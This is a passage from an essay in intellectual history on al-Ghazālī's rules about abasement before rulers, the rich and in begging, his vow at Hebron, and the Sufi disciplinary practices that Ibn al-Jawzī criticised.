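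This saves the definition, but it protects only the dignity that a scholar has as a scholar, which would give the cobbler little reason not to grovel before him. The cobbler needs a dignity that does not depend on his position, and Book 29 offers a basis for one. Al-Ghazālī argues there that pride towards other people is wrong partly because they are God's servants, as officers are the king's. The cobbler is also God's servant, so by the same reasoning he has no right to let anyone treat him as dirt. Al-Ghazālī does not draw this conclusion in Book 29.

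Al-Ghazālī also holds that the human spirit is "a lordly thing", which is why people long for perfection and for mastery over others. Vasalou shows that this made him uneasy because, although the longing for knowledge leads to a true perfection that survives death, the longing for power tempts a slave to behave like a lord. But a creature with something lordly in it cannot be fit only for disgrace, so that phrase in the cure must be an exaggeration or describe what human beings would be without God's gifts.

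One of his comparisons suggests the second reading. In the book on gratitude, he writes that God praises people for qualities He gave them, as if a king had washed a filthy servant, dressed him in the finest clothes and then told him how beautiful he was. Al-Ghazālī uses the story to show that the praise belongs to the king. The servant would be foolish to boast of the clothes and ungrateful to roll in the mud in them. A believer who thinks of his worth this way can refuse to degrade himself without claiming credit for that worth.

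## Al-Ghazālī on rulers, the rich and begging

Al-Ghazālī held that a scholar should welcome a visiting cobbler cheerfully but need not give up his own seat. He wrote separate rules for dealing with people more powerful than the scholar in Book 14 of the *Revival*, on lawful and unlawful things. Most of that book is about property, such as what to do with stolen goods whose owner has disappeared. The contents list of Mohammad Mahdi al-Sharif's translation, *Revival of Religion's Sciences* (2011), shows that the sixth chapter concerns "wrongful rulers" and covers attending their gatherings, visiting them often and honouring them. The chapter before it is about accepting their gifts. The two subjects are connected because al-Ghazālī thought that scholars in his time abased themselves before rulers mainly for money.

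### What a stipend costs

In Fazl-ul-Karim's abridged version, al-Ghazālī argues that scholars can no longer cite earlier precedents to justify taking money from bad rulers. He names several companions of the Prophet who accepted it from tyrants, and the jurist al-Shāfiʿī, who accepted gifts from the caliph Hārūn al-Rashīd and gave them all to his relatives. Earlier rulers, he says, gave to win over the learned, whereas the rulers of his own day give to people who flatter them with lies.

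In the full Arabic text, al-Ghazālī writes that a ruler will not give a scholar one dirham unless the scholar first abases himself by asking. The scholar must then keep coming to show respect, praise the ruler and pray for him, help with his schemes, add to the crowd at his audiences, profess love for him and cover up his crimes. Even a man as good as al-Shāfiʿī, he says, would have to do all this. A later work in the same tradition, *مختصر منهاج القاصدين* ("The Abridged Path of the Seekers"), shortens the list to abasement, asking and silence about wrongs.

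Al-Ghazālī thinks scholars have a rightful claim on the treasury, because they guard the religion as soldiers guard the state, so taking its money need not degrade them. The trouble is what rulers want in return. The rulers of his day, the Seljuks, had good reason to want a scholar's praise. This Turkish dynasty had entered Baghdad in 1055 as defenders of Sunni Islam. Larson (2024), drawing on the historian Omid Safi, describes how they promoted orthodoxy and engaged in "mythmaking" to justify their rule. A famous jurist who praised them in public was helping to justify it too, whatever he privately thought.

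### Four ways to sin at court

Al-Ghazālī writes that anyone who visits an unjust ruler risks disobeying God through his actions, silence, words or beliefs. He doubts that any visitor avoids all four. (Fazl-ul-Karim translates the fourth as "invocations", but the Arabic word, iʿtiqād, means belief or conviction.)

The sins of action are mostly gestures, such as bowing the head to a tyrant or kissing his hand. Silence is a sin because the visitor sees things at court that he has a duty to condemn. Al-Ghazālī mentions silk clothes, which Islamic law forbids to men, silver vessels, which it forbids to everyone, and lies and abuse. He accepts fear as an excuse for not speaking, but answers that the visitor could have stayed at home, where he would have seen nothing and had no duty to protest. The Prophet's advice against taking on a trial too heavy to bear reflects the same prudence.

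The sins of speech include praising the ruler, supporting his false statements and saying that one has longed to see him. A nod or a pleased expression at the wrong moment also counts as speech. Praise is especially bad because the speaker will almost certainly credit the ruler with qualities he lacks, and so will lie, act hypocritically and honour an oppressor. Ḥudhayfa, the companion who gave up leading the prayer out of fear of pride, called the gates of princes places of temptation. He said that a man goes in and ends up confirming the prince's lies and attributing to him virtues he does not have.

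A compliment to a ruler can, however, be advice rather than flattery. In his book on pride, Ghazzali relates that the preacher Ibn al-Sammāk told the caliph Hārūn al-Rashīd that his humility in high rank was nobler than the rank, praising a virtue he wanted Hārūn to practise. Hārūn exclaimed at how well he had put it. Ibn al-Sammāk then told him what a rich and handsome man must do to earn a place among the friends of God, and Hārūn wrote the advice down.

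Inner approval is the hardest of the four to detect. A visitor who tells a tyrant that he hopes to see him rule for many years is lying if he does not mean it. If he does mean it, al-Ghazālī thinks he is no better off, since he wants the oppression to continue. Al-Ghazālī includes a story in which God tells the prophet Joshua that He will destroy forty thousand good people along with sixty thousand wicked ones, because the good had eaten and drunk with the wicked and had not been angry at what angered God.

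Al-Ghazālī worries that regular visitors to a ruler's court lose their judgement, because its splendour makes them think less of what God has given them. A courtier may at first bow insincerely, knowing that he is flattering the ruler, and later come to believe that the ruler deserves it. This adds to al-Ghazālī's account of humility in Book 29, where abasement lay mainly in behaviour.

### Greeting, standing, bowing

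Al-Ghazālī considers it worst to visit a ruler, less bad to receive a visit from him and safest to keep out of his way. A scholar may go to court if the ruler commands it and refusing would harm the scholar or encourage the people to rebel. He may also go to stop an injustice to himself or someone else, provided he doesn't lie or praise anyone, and gives any advice that has a chance of success.

| Ruling | Gestures towards an unjust ruler |
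|---|---|
| Permitted | Greeting him; returning his greeting, which is a duty; standing in company when he comes to visit; praying that God will set him right |
| Better avoided | Standing for him when nobody else is present |
| Forbidden | Bowing; kissing his hand; praising him; agreeing with his falsehoods; praying for his long life without conditions |

Al-Ghazālī lifts the ban on bowing and hand-kissing for someone who acts out of fear. He also permits both gestures towards a just ruler, a scholar or anyone else whose religious merit calls for them. He cites Abū ʿUbayda, a companion and general, who kissed the caliph ʿUmar's hand in Syria without ʿUmar objecting. No posture is therefore abasing in itself, and whether a kiss is right depends partly on whether it is given to someone like ʿUmar or to a tyrant. Whether one may pray for a ruler's long life depends on the wording. Al-Ghazālī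 quotes a saying that whoever prays for a tyrant's long life loves sin, but he allows a prayer that God may lengthen the ruler's life in obedience to Him.

Al-Ghazālī gives two reasons why a scholar may stand up when a ruler visits. A ruler who calls on a scholar has honoured learning and deserves some honour in return. Officials also need some public respect, and he warns of a disturbance among the subjects if the scholar stays seated. When the two men are alone, the second reason no longer applies, and al-Ghazālī prefers the scholar to remain seated so that the ruler sees how little his power counts for beside religion.

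The scholar from the opening of this history received the governor in front of his students, so al-Ghazālī would allow him to stand up for him. He would be far less tolerant of the scholar's praise. In al-Ghazālī's view, a host visited by a ruler should tell him what religion commands and forbids, and especially warn him about wrongs he does not know he is committing. The scholar instead told the governor that his unjust ruling was good.

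Ḥammād b. Salama, an eighth-century scholar of Basra, handled such a visit better. The Abbasid prince Muḥammad b. Sulaymān found him in a room with a mat, a Qurʾan, a bag of books and a vessel for washing. The prince asked why the sight of Ḥammād always filled him with fear. Ḥammād replied with a hadith that everything fears a man who seeks only God's pleasure through his learning. The prince then offered him forty thousand dirhams, and Ḥammād's refusal made his reply easier to believe.

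Ṭāwūs, a scholar from Yemen, was much ruder. The caliph Hishām sent for him while on pilgrimage in Mecca. Ṭāwūs took off his shoes beside the royal carpet, greeted Hishām by name, sat down next to him without permission and asked him how he was. He neither kissed the caliph's hand nor called him Commander of the Faithful. Hishām wanted to kill him, and held back only because they were in the sanctuary. When Hishām demanded an explanation, Ṭāwūs replied that he removed his shoes before God five times a day and God had never punished him for it. He had not kissed Hishām's hand because he had heard ʿAlī, the fourth caliph, forbid kissing the hand of anyone outside one's family. Not all the believers were content with Hishām's rule, he said, so the title would have been a lie. He had greeted Hishām by name because God had called His prophets by their names. He had sat down because ʿAlī had also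 said that a man who sits while people stand around him is one of the inmates of hell.

Al-Ghazālī clearly admires Ṭāwūs, but his own rules do not require anyone to go so far. They permit kissing a scholar's hand, which ʿAlī's saying does not, and they would have allowed a man in danger of execution to bow without sin. The answer about the title is the strongest of the five. Ṭāwūs took "Commander of the Faithful" as a statement of fact and declined to make it, although most people treat titles as a polite form of words. The answer about the shoes is weaker, because a caliph may have reason to mind a gesture even if God does not mind it.

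These rules also suggest a limit to how far custom can determine what people owe each other. In Book 29, al-Ghazālī lets custom decide that a cobbler has no claim to a scholar's seat. Yet he forbids bowing at court, although custom required it, so custom must give way where a gesture would help someone do wrong. He cites a hadith that whoever honours a transgressor helps to destroy Islam. The harm in a bow therefore extends beyond the person who bows, since people who see a respected scholar honour an oppressor may conclude that the oppression is acceptable.

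### Two thirds of one's religion

Al-Ghazālī holds that someone who humbles himself before a rich man solely because of the man's wealth loses two thirds of his religion, even if the rich man has wronged nobody. He argues that humbling oneself before an oppressor must therefore be much worse.

The saying circulated as a hadith, but *Da'if Ahadith*, an online collection of weak reports, grades it weak. The four works it cites for the saying are late catalogues of dubious reports, one of them titled as an explanation of "what is not hadith". In a harsher version, the Prophet asks God to curse a poor man who humbles himself before a rich man for his money. Critics classed that version as a fabrication, and Ibn al-Jawzī, a twelfth-century critic, included it in his book of forged hadiths. Al-Ghazālī states the two-thirds saying as a maxim in this passage and does not attribute it to the Prophet.

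Al-Qushayrī preserves his teacher Abū ʿAlī al-Daqqāq's explanation of the two thirds. In his account, a person consists of body, tongue and heart. Someone who humbles himself before a rich man with body and tongue has given away two of the three, and if he also believes in his heart that the money makes the man superior, he has lost his religion altogether. The arithmetic is fanciful, but it matches al-Ghazālī's list of sins at court, which also moves from gestures to speech to conviction.

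The saying uses the verb tawāḍaʿa, from the same root as tawāḍuʿ, rather than a word for abasement. The fault lies entirely in the reason for the behaviour, which might be perfectly good humility if the rich man were one's teacher or father.

Al-Ghazālī's argument does not need the hadith, because it depends only on the premise that wealth gives nobody a claim to reverence. To support that premise, he also cites Ibn al-Mubārak's advice to be humble towards the poorer and lofty towards the richer, so that both understand that worldly advantage means nothing to you. If honestly acquired wealth gives a man no claim to reverence, power that he uses to rob people can hardly give him one.

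The step from the rich man to the oppressor is not fully secure, however, because people humble themselves before a rich man in the hope of gain, but often before a tyrant out of fear, which al-Ghazālī himself excuses. The argument therefore works best against ambitious courtiers and hardly applies to frightened ones. Al-Ghazālī would have to rely on the point about honouring transgressors to criticise a visitor who bows only out of respect for the office.

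A visitor cannot always easily tell whether he is honouring a man or the man's position. In Book 14 al-Ghazālī gives a test for a similar problem, although he applies it only to presents. A tax collector sent out by the Prophet came back with the revenue and kept some things that people had given him personally. The Prophet asked whether he would have received them if he had stayed in his parents' house. ʿUmar b. ʿAbd al-ʿAzīz likewise refused presents as caliph, and when someone objected that the Prophet had accepted them, he answered that they had been presents to the Prophet but were bribes to him. A visitor could ask the same question about his own deference. If he would not lower his eyes to the man if the man were in his parents' house, without office or fortune, he is honouring the office or the fortune.

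### Why begging is forbidden

Al-Ghazālī discusses begging in Book 34, on poverty and renunciation. He admires the poor, which makes the ban on begging more striking. In Fazl-ul-Karim's version, the Prophet teaches that the poor will enter Paradise five hundred years before the rich. He also refuses when the rich men of Arabia ask for separate visiting days to avoid sitting with paupers. But al-Ghazālī praises only some of the poor. A greedy poor man gets no merit from his poverty, while God loves the poor man with a large family who refrains from asking. The highest rank belongs to someone who does not care whether money comes. Ibrāhīm b. Adham, a prince who became an ascetic, turned down ten thousand dirhams because he did not want his name struck off the register of the poor.

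Al-Ghazālī argues that begging is unlawful in principle and that only necessity or a pressing need permits it. He gives three reasons. First, begging is a complaint against God, because the beggar announces that God has not given him enough, just as a slave who begged would make people think badly of his master. Second, it abases the beggar before someone other than God. Third, it usually hurts the person he asks, who may give only because he is ashamed to refuse, or may refuse and feel like a miser.

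Al-Ghazālī's reason about abasement is that a believer may abase himself before God, since his honour lies in that, but should not abase himself before other people without necessity, because they are God's servants just as he is. This supplies the conclusion missing from Book 29, that a servant of God should not let himself be despised. The argument does not depend on learning, birth or office, so it applies to a cobbler as much as to a scholar. It also explains why dhull can be good before God and bad before a governor without the word changing its meaning.

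Al-Ghazālī says that in the widest sense everyone except God is poor, because everyone else depends on Him. A beggar who pleads with a rich man is therefore pleading with another dependant, who has only received more for now. An ascetic in *مختصر منهاج القاصدين* takes this attitude when a prince asks why he never visits. He answers that people come to the prince so that they can do without others, and that he can do without the prince because of the One who made the prince rich.

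Al-Ghazālī allows that some requests for help involve no abasement. He says that a person can avoid it by asking his father, a relative, a friend who will not think less of him, or a generous man who keeps money for such purposes and is glad when someone takes it. So the abasement comes from asking someone who will look down on the asker, not from needing help or admitting the need.

Because begging can hurt the giver, al-Ghazālī holds that a beggar has no right to keep money that a man hands over only because other people are watching. He sees no difference before God between taking someone's property by beating his skin with a stick and taking it by beating his heart with shame. A beggar's grovelling can therefore be a form of extortion. This means that abasement can harm others as well as the person who lowers himself, who is usually seen as the only one to suffer. The scholar who praises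 the governor may similarly be pressing him to pay.

### How much need is enough?

Al-Ghazālī divides the need behind a request into four levels. The highest is necessity, as when a man is starving and fears death or illness, or has nothing to cover his body. He may ask if he cannot earn what he lacks. An idle man who is able to work may not ask, unless he is a student whose studies take up all his time.

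Al-Ghazālī ranks important need below necessity. One example is a man who has a coat in winter but no shirt under it, so that the cold hurts him without endangering him. Another is a man who needs the fare for a journey that he could make on foot with great difficulty. Al-Ghazālī allows both to ask, though patience would be better, but they must describe their situation truthfully, so the first man should say that the cold is hard to bear, not that it is killing him.

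A slight need is wanting, for example, a better garment to wear over patched clothes when going out, or something to eat with one's bread. Asking is then disliked, and it becomes forbidden if it involves deceit, complaint against God, abasement or hurt to the giver. The man in patched clothes may be trying to escape contempt, but if he abases himself in private to get the garment, he has already suffered what he hoped to avoid. Someone who asks for what he already has is sinning.

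People also asked how much a man could own and still be entitled to beg. In a hadith that Hadith Unlocked gives from Ibn Māja's collection, the Prophet warns that whoever begs when he has enough will come to the resurrection with his begging as scratches on his face. The punishment fits the offence, because begging damages a man's dignity and the scratches make that damage visible. Asked how much is enough, the Prophet answers fifty dirhams or its value in gold. One of the narrators, Ḥakīm b. Jubayr, had a doubtful reputation. When a listener told Sufyān, who was transmitting the hadith, that the critic Shuʿba would not transmit from Ḥakīm, Sufyān replied that he had also heard the report from Zubayd.

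Other hadiths set the limit at forty dirhams, or at a day's food. Al-Ghazālī suggests that these limits suit people in different circumstances. A man who has a year's supplies may not ask. One who has enough for today may ask for tomorrow's needs only if he will not have the chance to ask then. Al-Ghazālī acknowledges that this leaves much to the man's conscience, and advises him to consult his heart and trust God for the future.

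The rules on begging and those on visiting rulers have the same structure. Both forbid people to lower themselves before other human beings, make exceptions for need or fear, and stop people from claiming an exception too easily. Someone who enters a palace and pleads fear is like an able-bodied beggar who pleads hunger, since each could have avoided the necessity. The two cases are most alike for the scholar who depends on a stipend, because al-Ghazālī lists asking first among the things such a man has to do.

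Some Sufi teachers nevertheless sent their disciples out to beg as a discipline.

### The vow at Hebron

Al-Ghazālī had spent years at the kind of court he warned against. Quasem (1972) recounts in *Al-Ghazali's Ethics* that he joined the travelling court of Niẓām al-Mulk, the vizier who ran the Seljuk empire, in about 1085 and was in great favour there for six years. In 1091 he took up the chair of law at the Niẓāmiyya, the vizier's college in Baghdad, where he taught more than three hundred students. He resigned in 1095, gave away most of his money and left for Damascus.

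Historians disagree about why al-Ghazālī left. Farid Jabre thought he feared assassination by the Ismāʿīlīs, a Shia movement he had attacked in his writings, and Duncan Macdonald suspected that he feared the new Seljuk sultan. Quasem rejects both explanations and accepts al-Ghazālī's own, that he feared the Day of Judgement. Al-Ghazālī had concluded that he was teaching for fame. He could have believed that courts endangered both his soul and his life.

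From Damascus he went to Jerusalem and then to Hebron, where in 1096, at the tomb of Abraham, he vowed not to visit any ruler, take any ruler's money or engage in public disputations. The vow is stricter than Book 14, which permits visits under compulsion or to prevent an injustice, and allows some gifts. Perhaps he was applying to himself his advice that the proud should go further than the rule requires.

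He describes the vow in his Persian letters, which also show how hard it was to keep. In 1106 Fakhr al-Mulk, a son of Niẓām al-Mulk and vizier to the Seljuk prince Sanjar, brought him back to teach at the Niẓāmiyya in Nishapur. Al-Ghazālī explains in his autobiography that the order was so insistent that continuing to refuse would have caused a breach. Teaching at a state college did not strictly break any of the three promises unless he drew a salary, but it brought back much of what he had fled.

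His enemies then accused him before Sanjar, who summoned him. Al-Ghazālī went as far as Mashhad, near the royal camp, and stopped there. He wrote to Sanjar that he had kept his vow for twelve years, that earlier rulers had excused him, and that he was staying away from the camp to honour his promise at Abraham's tomb. Sanjar insisted, and al-Ghazālī went. This broke his vow, though hardly willingly, but it was permissible under Book 14 because the ruler had commanded it. According to a hadith in al-Suyūṭī's collection, *The Narrations of the Authorities in Disapproval of Visiting Rulers and Sultans*, a scholar who comes to a ruler "willingly" will share his punishment in hell, which leaves room to excuse a scholar who was commanded to come.

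The letters are courteous. Al-Ghazālī opens one to Sanjar with a prayer that God let him enjoy his worldly kingdom and give him another in the next world beside which the whole earth will look small. This is close to the kind of prayer he restricts in Book 14, but he quickly turns it towards the hereafter. He then pleads for the people of Tus, his home region, whom bad harvests and taxes had ruined, and his bluntness suggests that he was not seeking a stipend. He tells Sanjar that the necks of the Muslims are breaking with hardship while the necks of Sanjar's horses are weighed down with collars of gold.

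*Counsel for Kings*, a Persian book of advice addressed to a Seljuk ruler, is less reliable evidence of how he spoke to the powerful. In the introduction to RISSC's translation, *Counsel for Kings* (2023), the publishers note that parts of the second half seem out of place, especially a closing section on women plainly not meant for a sultan. They wonder whether a copyist added material because he found the book too short. The Persian manuscript behind the standard edition dates only from 1850, so the question remains open.

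Shortly before al-Ghazālī died in 1111, the Seljuk authorities offered him his old chair in Baghdad. He declined, citing his students in Tus, his family and his vow. He wrote that in Baghdad he would have to hold disputations and pay his respects at the caliph's palace.

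## Abasement as spiritual training, and its critics

Al-Ghazālī forbade begging for anyone who could manage without it, yet he told Sufi masters to send an arrogant novice to the market to beg, and to make him keep at it. This was one of several treatments, each countering a fault with its opposite, as physicians of his time treated a hot illness with cooling drugs. He also told masters to take a rich novice's money and spend it, set a lazy one to clean latrines and work in the smoke of the kitchen, and make a greedy one fast. The Baghdad preacher Ibn al-Jawzī (d. 1201) quotes and attacks the advice about begging in *The Devil's Deceptions*.

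Sufis expected the nafs, the lower self or ego, to resist such treatment, and they trained it by refusing what it wanted. *On Opposing the Ego (Mukhalafat al-nafs) and Remembering One's Faults (Dhikr uyubiha)* (2007), a translated chapter of al-Qushayrī's handbook, describes a master who said his ego had begged him for thirty or forty years to dip a carrot in date syrup, and who had never given in. In the same chapter, the amir of Balkh sends a present to the ascetic Ḥātim al-Aṣamm, who accepts it. Asked why, Ḥātim explains that accepting humiliated him and honoured the amir, while refusing would have done the reverse. Ḥammād b. Salama had turned down a prince's money to keep his independence, but Ḥātim suspected that such a refusal would please his ego too much.

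### Kitchens, begging and blame

The mildest training was housework. Khalil describes how the Mevlevis, the order of whirling dervishes that goes back to Rūmī, made a candidate cook and clean for the community for 1,001 days. If he proved sincere, they tied a small band round his tall cap and admitted him. Otherwise, they turned his sandals to face the road and politely saw him off. Khalil writes that candidates failed because they could not overcome their egos while serving others, not because the order's austerities were too hard. The Halveti-Jerrahi order, founded in the Ottoman Empire in the early eighteenth century, still has new members start by serving tea and cleaning washrooms.

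One branch of the Shādhilīs, a North African order, told new members to exchange their good clothes for patched robes and go out to beg. Khalil adds that teachers did not always insist on this for people who found such things easy, and that they thought it most useful for officials and religious dignitaries. He gives no source for the practice, but Ibn ʿAjība (d. 1809), a religious scholar of Tetouan in Morocco, wrote in his autobiography about begging in public at his master's command, in a town where people knew him as a teacher.

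Unlike kitchen work, a scholar's begging produces nothing useful, and it works as an exercise only if people see him. Sahl al-Tustarī (d. 896), an early Sufi, explained why being seen mattered. A man in Mecca asked him for advice and then said he could not follow it "on account of the people". Sahl told his disciples that nobody reaches the goal until either other people disappear from his sight, because he knows that only God can help or harm him, or his ego shrinks until he does not care how they see him.

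The Malāmatiyya, or People of Blame, who appeared in Nishapur, in Iran, in the ninth century, also worried about other people's opinions. They thought that admired piety soon becomes a performance, so they hid theirs. They worked at ordinary trades and dressed like their neighbours rather than in clothes that marked them as Sufis. One of their leaders was Ḥamdūn al-Qaṣṣār, who said that a humble man thinks nobody needs him. They had some support in the Qurʾan, since the verse that calls believers adhilla towards one another (Q 5:54) also praises them for not fearing anyone's blame.

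Some admirers of the Malāmatiyya went beyond not fearing blame and sought it. Al-Hujwīrī, who wrote a Persian manual of Sufism in the eleventh century, tells how a crowd came out to welcome Abū Yazīd al-Bisṭāmī during the fasting month of Ramaḍān. Abū Yazīd began to eat a loaf of bread, and the crowd left in disgust. He was on a journey, and the law excuses travellers from the fast, so he had lost his reputation without committing a sin. Al-Hujwīrī doubted people who court blame, objecting that they think about the public just as much as people who court praise. This is a serious criticism because the Malāmatiyya wanted above all to stop thinking about the public.

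### A slap for a nut

Abū Yazīd also gave the most notorious prescription. In the version Ibn al-Jawzī quotes, a regular member of Abū Yazīd's circle has fasted every day and prayed every night for thirty years, but still lacks Abū Yazīd's knowledge. Abū Yazīd tells him that three hundred more years would not get him an ant's weight of it. When the man asks for a cure, Abū Yazīd tells him to shave off his hair and beard, hang a bag of nuts round his neck, gather the children in the market and offer a nut to every child who slaps him.

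The man exclaims, "Glory be to God!" Abū Yazīd answers that even these words are idolatry when the man says them, because he is glorifying himself. Presumably he means that the man is shocked that anyone could ask this of a person like him. The man says he cannot do it and asks for something else. Abū Yazīd replies that he must lose his ego before he comes back.

Every fast gave this man something more to be proud of, so more fasting could not help him. His standing as a holy man held him back, and Abū Yazīd prescribed losing it. A beard was a sign of dignity, and a pious elder could normally count on the respect of children. Al-Ghazālī, who tells the story in the *Revival*, calls the prescription a medicine for someone sick from looking at himself and from having others look at him. Nimatullahi's *The Cure of the Ego*, a retelling by a present-day Sufi order, makes the reasoning plainer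 by having the master send the ascetic to the neighbourhood where people know him best and bow their heads when he passes.

Nobody in the story is slapped, because the man refuses. His refusal shows him, or at least the reader, a pride that thirty years of devotion had not lessened. The prescription may therefore have been a test, like the ones al-Ghazālī set for hidden pride, although Abū Yazīd gives no hint that he would have stopped the man before he reached the market.

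### Ibn al-Jawzī's objections

Ibn al-Jawzī read the story as an instruction and was appalled by it. People still disagree about how hostile he was to Sufis. Afif, in *The critic of Sufism who became its archivist*, writes that Ibn al-Jawzī meant to expose Sufism as heresy, though many now read his book for the Sufi teachings it preserves. Rabbani, in *What Is the Stance of Ibn Al-Jawzi Regarding Sufism*, answers that he criticised every part of society, including scholars and rulers. The book's contents partly support Rabbani. It has chapters on jurists, preachers, governors, the rich and the poor, and Ibn al-Jawzī credits the early Sufis with insisting on the Qurʾan and the Prophet's example. But the chapter on Sufis fills nearly half of the English translation.

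Ibn al-Jawzī replied to Abū Yazīd that the law of Islam contains nothing like this treatment and forbids parts of it. He quoted the short form of the Prophet's saying that a believer does not humiliate himself. The full form, about trials too heavy to bear, would also have supported his argument, since the man in the story says that he cannot do what Abū Yazīd asks. Ibn al-Jawzī held that under the law people should protect their honour, and that their consent to an insult does not make it lawful, so nobody may slap a clown even if he asks for it.

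Ibn al-Jawzī's case is strongest against a Sufi called Ibn al-Kuraynī, who arrived in a town and became famous there for his righteousness. To get rid of this fame, he stole someone's clothes from the bathhouse. People chased him, beat him and named him the bathhouse thief, and he said this calmed his ego. Al-Ghazālī repeated the story and commented that such men sometimes treated themselves in ways a jurist would not allow. Ibn al-Jawzī objected that the clothes belonged to somebody else. Al-Shāfiʿī, whose school of law al-Ghazālī taught, had ruled that a man who steals clothes from a bathhouse should lose his hand. The theft surprised Ibn al-Jawzī less than the fact that Sufism had led al-Ghazālī, a jurist, to abandon the law.

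He compared this reasoning to that of sultans who execute people the law would spare and say that politics requires it. The comparison is a good one, because if the health of one's soul can justify taking a stranger's clothes, a sufficiently important purpose could seemingly justify anything. Begging as a discipline has the same problem, since the novice's spiritual purpose does not help the shopkeeper he shames into giving.

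Ibn al-Jawzī also argued from human dignity, writing that God has honoured human beings and so it is wrong for a man to degrade himself in front of others. He applied this to ʿAlī ibn Bābawayh, who bought some meat, felt embarrassed to carry it home in public, and so walked home with it hanging from a rope round his neck. Ibn Bābawayh broke no law, and the argument is weaker here. The Prophet carried his own shopping without embarrassment, and al-Ghazālī recommended doing so as a test of pride. Hanging the meat round his neck made Ibn Bābawayh's errand a spectacle, but Ibn al-Jawzī's objection was more general. He thought it natural and proper for a man to want to look good to others. Al-Muḥāsibī would have examined that wish for ostentation.

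The two sides disagree partly about reputation. The Malāmatiyya see a good reputation as a temptation, while Ibn al-Jawzī thinks a Muslim owes it to himself and others to protect his, because Muslims are God's witnesses on earth. When some companions passed the Prophet while he was talking to a woman, he told them that she was his wife Ṣafiyya, so that they would not suspect him. Ḥudhayfa once missed the Friday prayer and hid so that nobody would think badly of him. On this view, Abū Yazīd did some harm by eating the loaf, even though it was legal, because he led a crowd into a false judgement.

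Ibn al-Jawzī was less fair to the Malāmatiyya when he described them simply as people who commit sins to lose the public's respect. He compared them to a fornicator who avoids contraception because he has heard that the law dislikes it. His description fits the bathhouse thief, but hardly a Nishapur tradesman who kept quiet about his fasting. He criticized the begging on al-Ghazālī's list, asking how a man able to earn his living could be allowed to beg, but he did not object to the kitchen and latrine work. He probably would not have objected to the Mevlevi novice's service either.

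### A temporary dose

Defenders of the harsher practices answer that these were medicine for the proud. Khalil writes that normative Sufi teachers allowed extreme measures only temporarily, perhaps to treat a patient overcome by self-importance, and that Ibn al-Jawzī sometimes failed to appreciate this. Khalil adds that the nafs Sufis attacked was the lower self, which stands in the way of something higher, and not the whole human being whom God had honoured.

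The distinction between the lower self and the whole person does not quite answer Ibn al-Jawzī, since the children's slaps would land on the whole person. The comparison to a dose of medicine is a better answer, but it covers only treatments that end. The Mevlevis counted the days, and the Shādhilīs could excuse a man from begging once he no longer found it hard, which fits al-Ghazālī's warning about coming to enjoy fawning. A man who courts blame all his life has no such limit. The treatment must also suit the patient. Miskawayh's coward, who already puts up with every insult, might well be the most willing to go to the market with a bag of nuts, but going would make him worse.

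Even as medicine, the treatment cannot excuse harm to bystanders. A sick man may swallow something bitter, but he may not steal it.

### Was it the mainstream?

Khalil judges that the more self-abasing forms of humility, including the stories about the Malāmatiyya, did not represent the mainstream of Sufism. He notes that Sufis themselves criticised such excesses, for example in *The Book of Flashes* by al-Sarrāj (d. 988). Al-Hujwīrī's remark about courting blame is another example. Abū Saʿīd's description of the Prophet as humble "without abasement", which al-Qushayrī included in his handbook, also supports Khalil's view.

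Other evidence counts against Khalil. Al-Ghazālī included the bathhouse thief and the bag of nuts in the *Revival*, which Khalil himself calls one of the most widely read ethical works in Islam. Al-Qushayrī, about as mainstream an author as Sufism has, recounts Ḥātim's chosen humiliation. Even al-Sarrāj offers uncertain support. Ibn al-Jawzī quotes him on Abū al-Ḥusayn al-Nūrī, who stood on a bridge and threw three hundred dinars into the river one by one. Some people thought al-Nūrī should have spent the money on good works. Al-Sarrāj objected only that, if the coins had distracted al-Nūrī from God for the blink of an eye, he should have thrown them in all at once.

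Popular stories show what Sufis admired, or at least enjoyed hearing, but they are poor evidence of what most Sufis did, because stealing trousers to save one's soul is more memorable than sweeping the floor. Better evidence would come from the rules of the orders and from novices' own accounts, which could show how many people had to beg, for how long, and whether masters stopped the treatment once it had worked. Khalil would be right if these records showed short periods of begging for a few eminent recruits, but wrong if they showed that begging was a normal stage for everyone or that masters humiliated disciples for years.

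On the evidence so far, Khalil's judgement seems sound for theft and slapping, which appear as the acts or sayings of individuals. It is less convincing if it extends to menial service and begging. A 1,001-day programme with its own admission ceremony is an institution, and so was the Shādhilī rule for new members, as he describes it.

### "I am nothing"

Al-Darqāwī (d. 1823) belonged to the Shādhilī order, and Ibn ʿAjība's master was one of his disciples, so he did not oppose begging. He warned about what a novice might do with his own lowness. He told a disciple to replace both "I am nothing" and "I am something", which each begin with "I", with "Allāh". When asked how to cure the soul, he answered that one should forget it, because a man who does not forget himself does not remember God.

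Khalil compares the danger to low self-esteem, in which a person keeps measuring what he lacks against what other people seem to have. He calls self-loathing a narcissism of self-hate, and pride a narcissism of self-aggrandisement. The phrase is a bit harsh on people who suffer from self-loathing, but it explains why a treatment for pride can seem to work and still fail. A person who stops admiring himself and starts despising himself is still thinking only about himself.

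Ibn al-Jawzī tells the story of ʿAbdullāh al-Jūnī, a latrine cleaner whose ego told him one day that he was wasting his life. Al-Jūnī asked it whether it was too proud to serve God's servants, then jumped into the filth and began putting some in his mouth, until people pulled him out and washed him. He used to say that he owed his fame to the latrine and not to the mosque. Ibn al-Jawzī objected that al-Jūnī had become famous through a sin, but he overlooked something at least as troubling, which is that al-Jūnī was keeping track of his fame.

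Al-Darqāwī's advice gives a reason to prefer cooking in the lodge to begging in the market. Cooking for a whole lodge keeps the cook's attention on the food, whereas a beggar in a patched robe has little to think about except how he looks to the people he used to know.

### Obeying a master

A proud man is unlikely to prescribe any of this for himself, and if he did, he could take pride in being so hard on himself. He needs someone else to diagnose him, and the Sufis gave this task to a master (shaykh). *The teacher-disciple relationship in Islam*, an extract from al-Ghazālī, compares the disciple to a blind man on the edge of a river who clings to his guide. Al-Ghazālī says the disciple must follow his master in everything and never oppose him, and that he gains more from his master's mistakes than from being right by himself.

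Al-Ghazālī had told believers not to abase themselves before other people without necessity, but here he seems to require such abasement. The usual defence is that the master is a physician of the soul. Khalil writes that teachers advised disciples whose discernment was not yet good enough to guide them. A patient who follows a physician's orders has not abased himself, and neither has a traveller who follows a guide. The disciple also chose to come and, unlike a courtier, wants no money or favour from the master. Al-ʿAskarī would presumably call the disciple's deference humility as long as the disciple remains able to leave.

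The comparison with a physician fails when the master makes mistakes. A patient can ask what a drug is for and go elsewhere if it makes him ill, but al-Ghazālī's disciple may do neither. If even the master's errors benefit him, no outcome can give him reason to doubt the master. The claim about errors has some merit when the order is harmless. If the disciple's illness is self-will, sweeping a clean floor may treat it as well as sweeping a dirty one. But a mistaken order can also be dangerous, as when a guide errs at the edge of a river and drowns both himself and the person he is leading.

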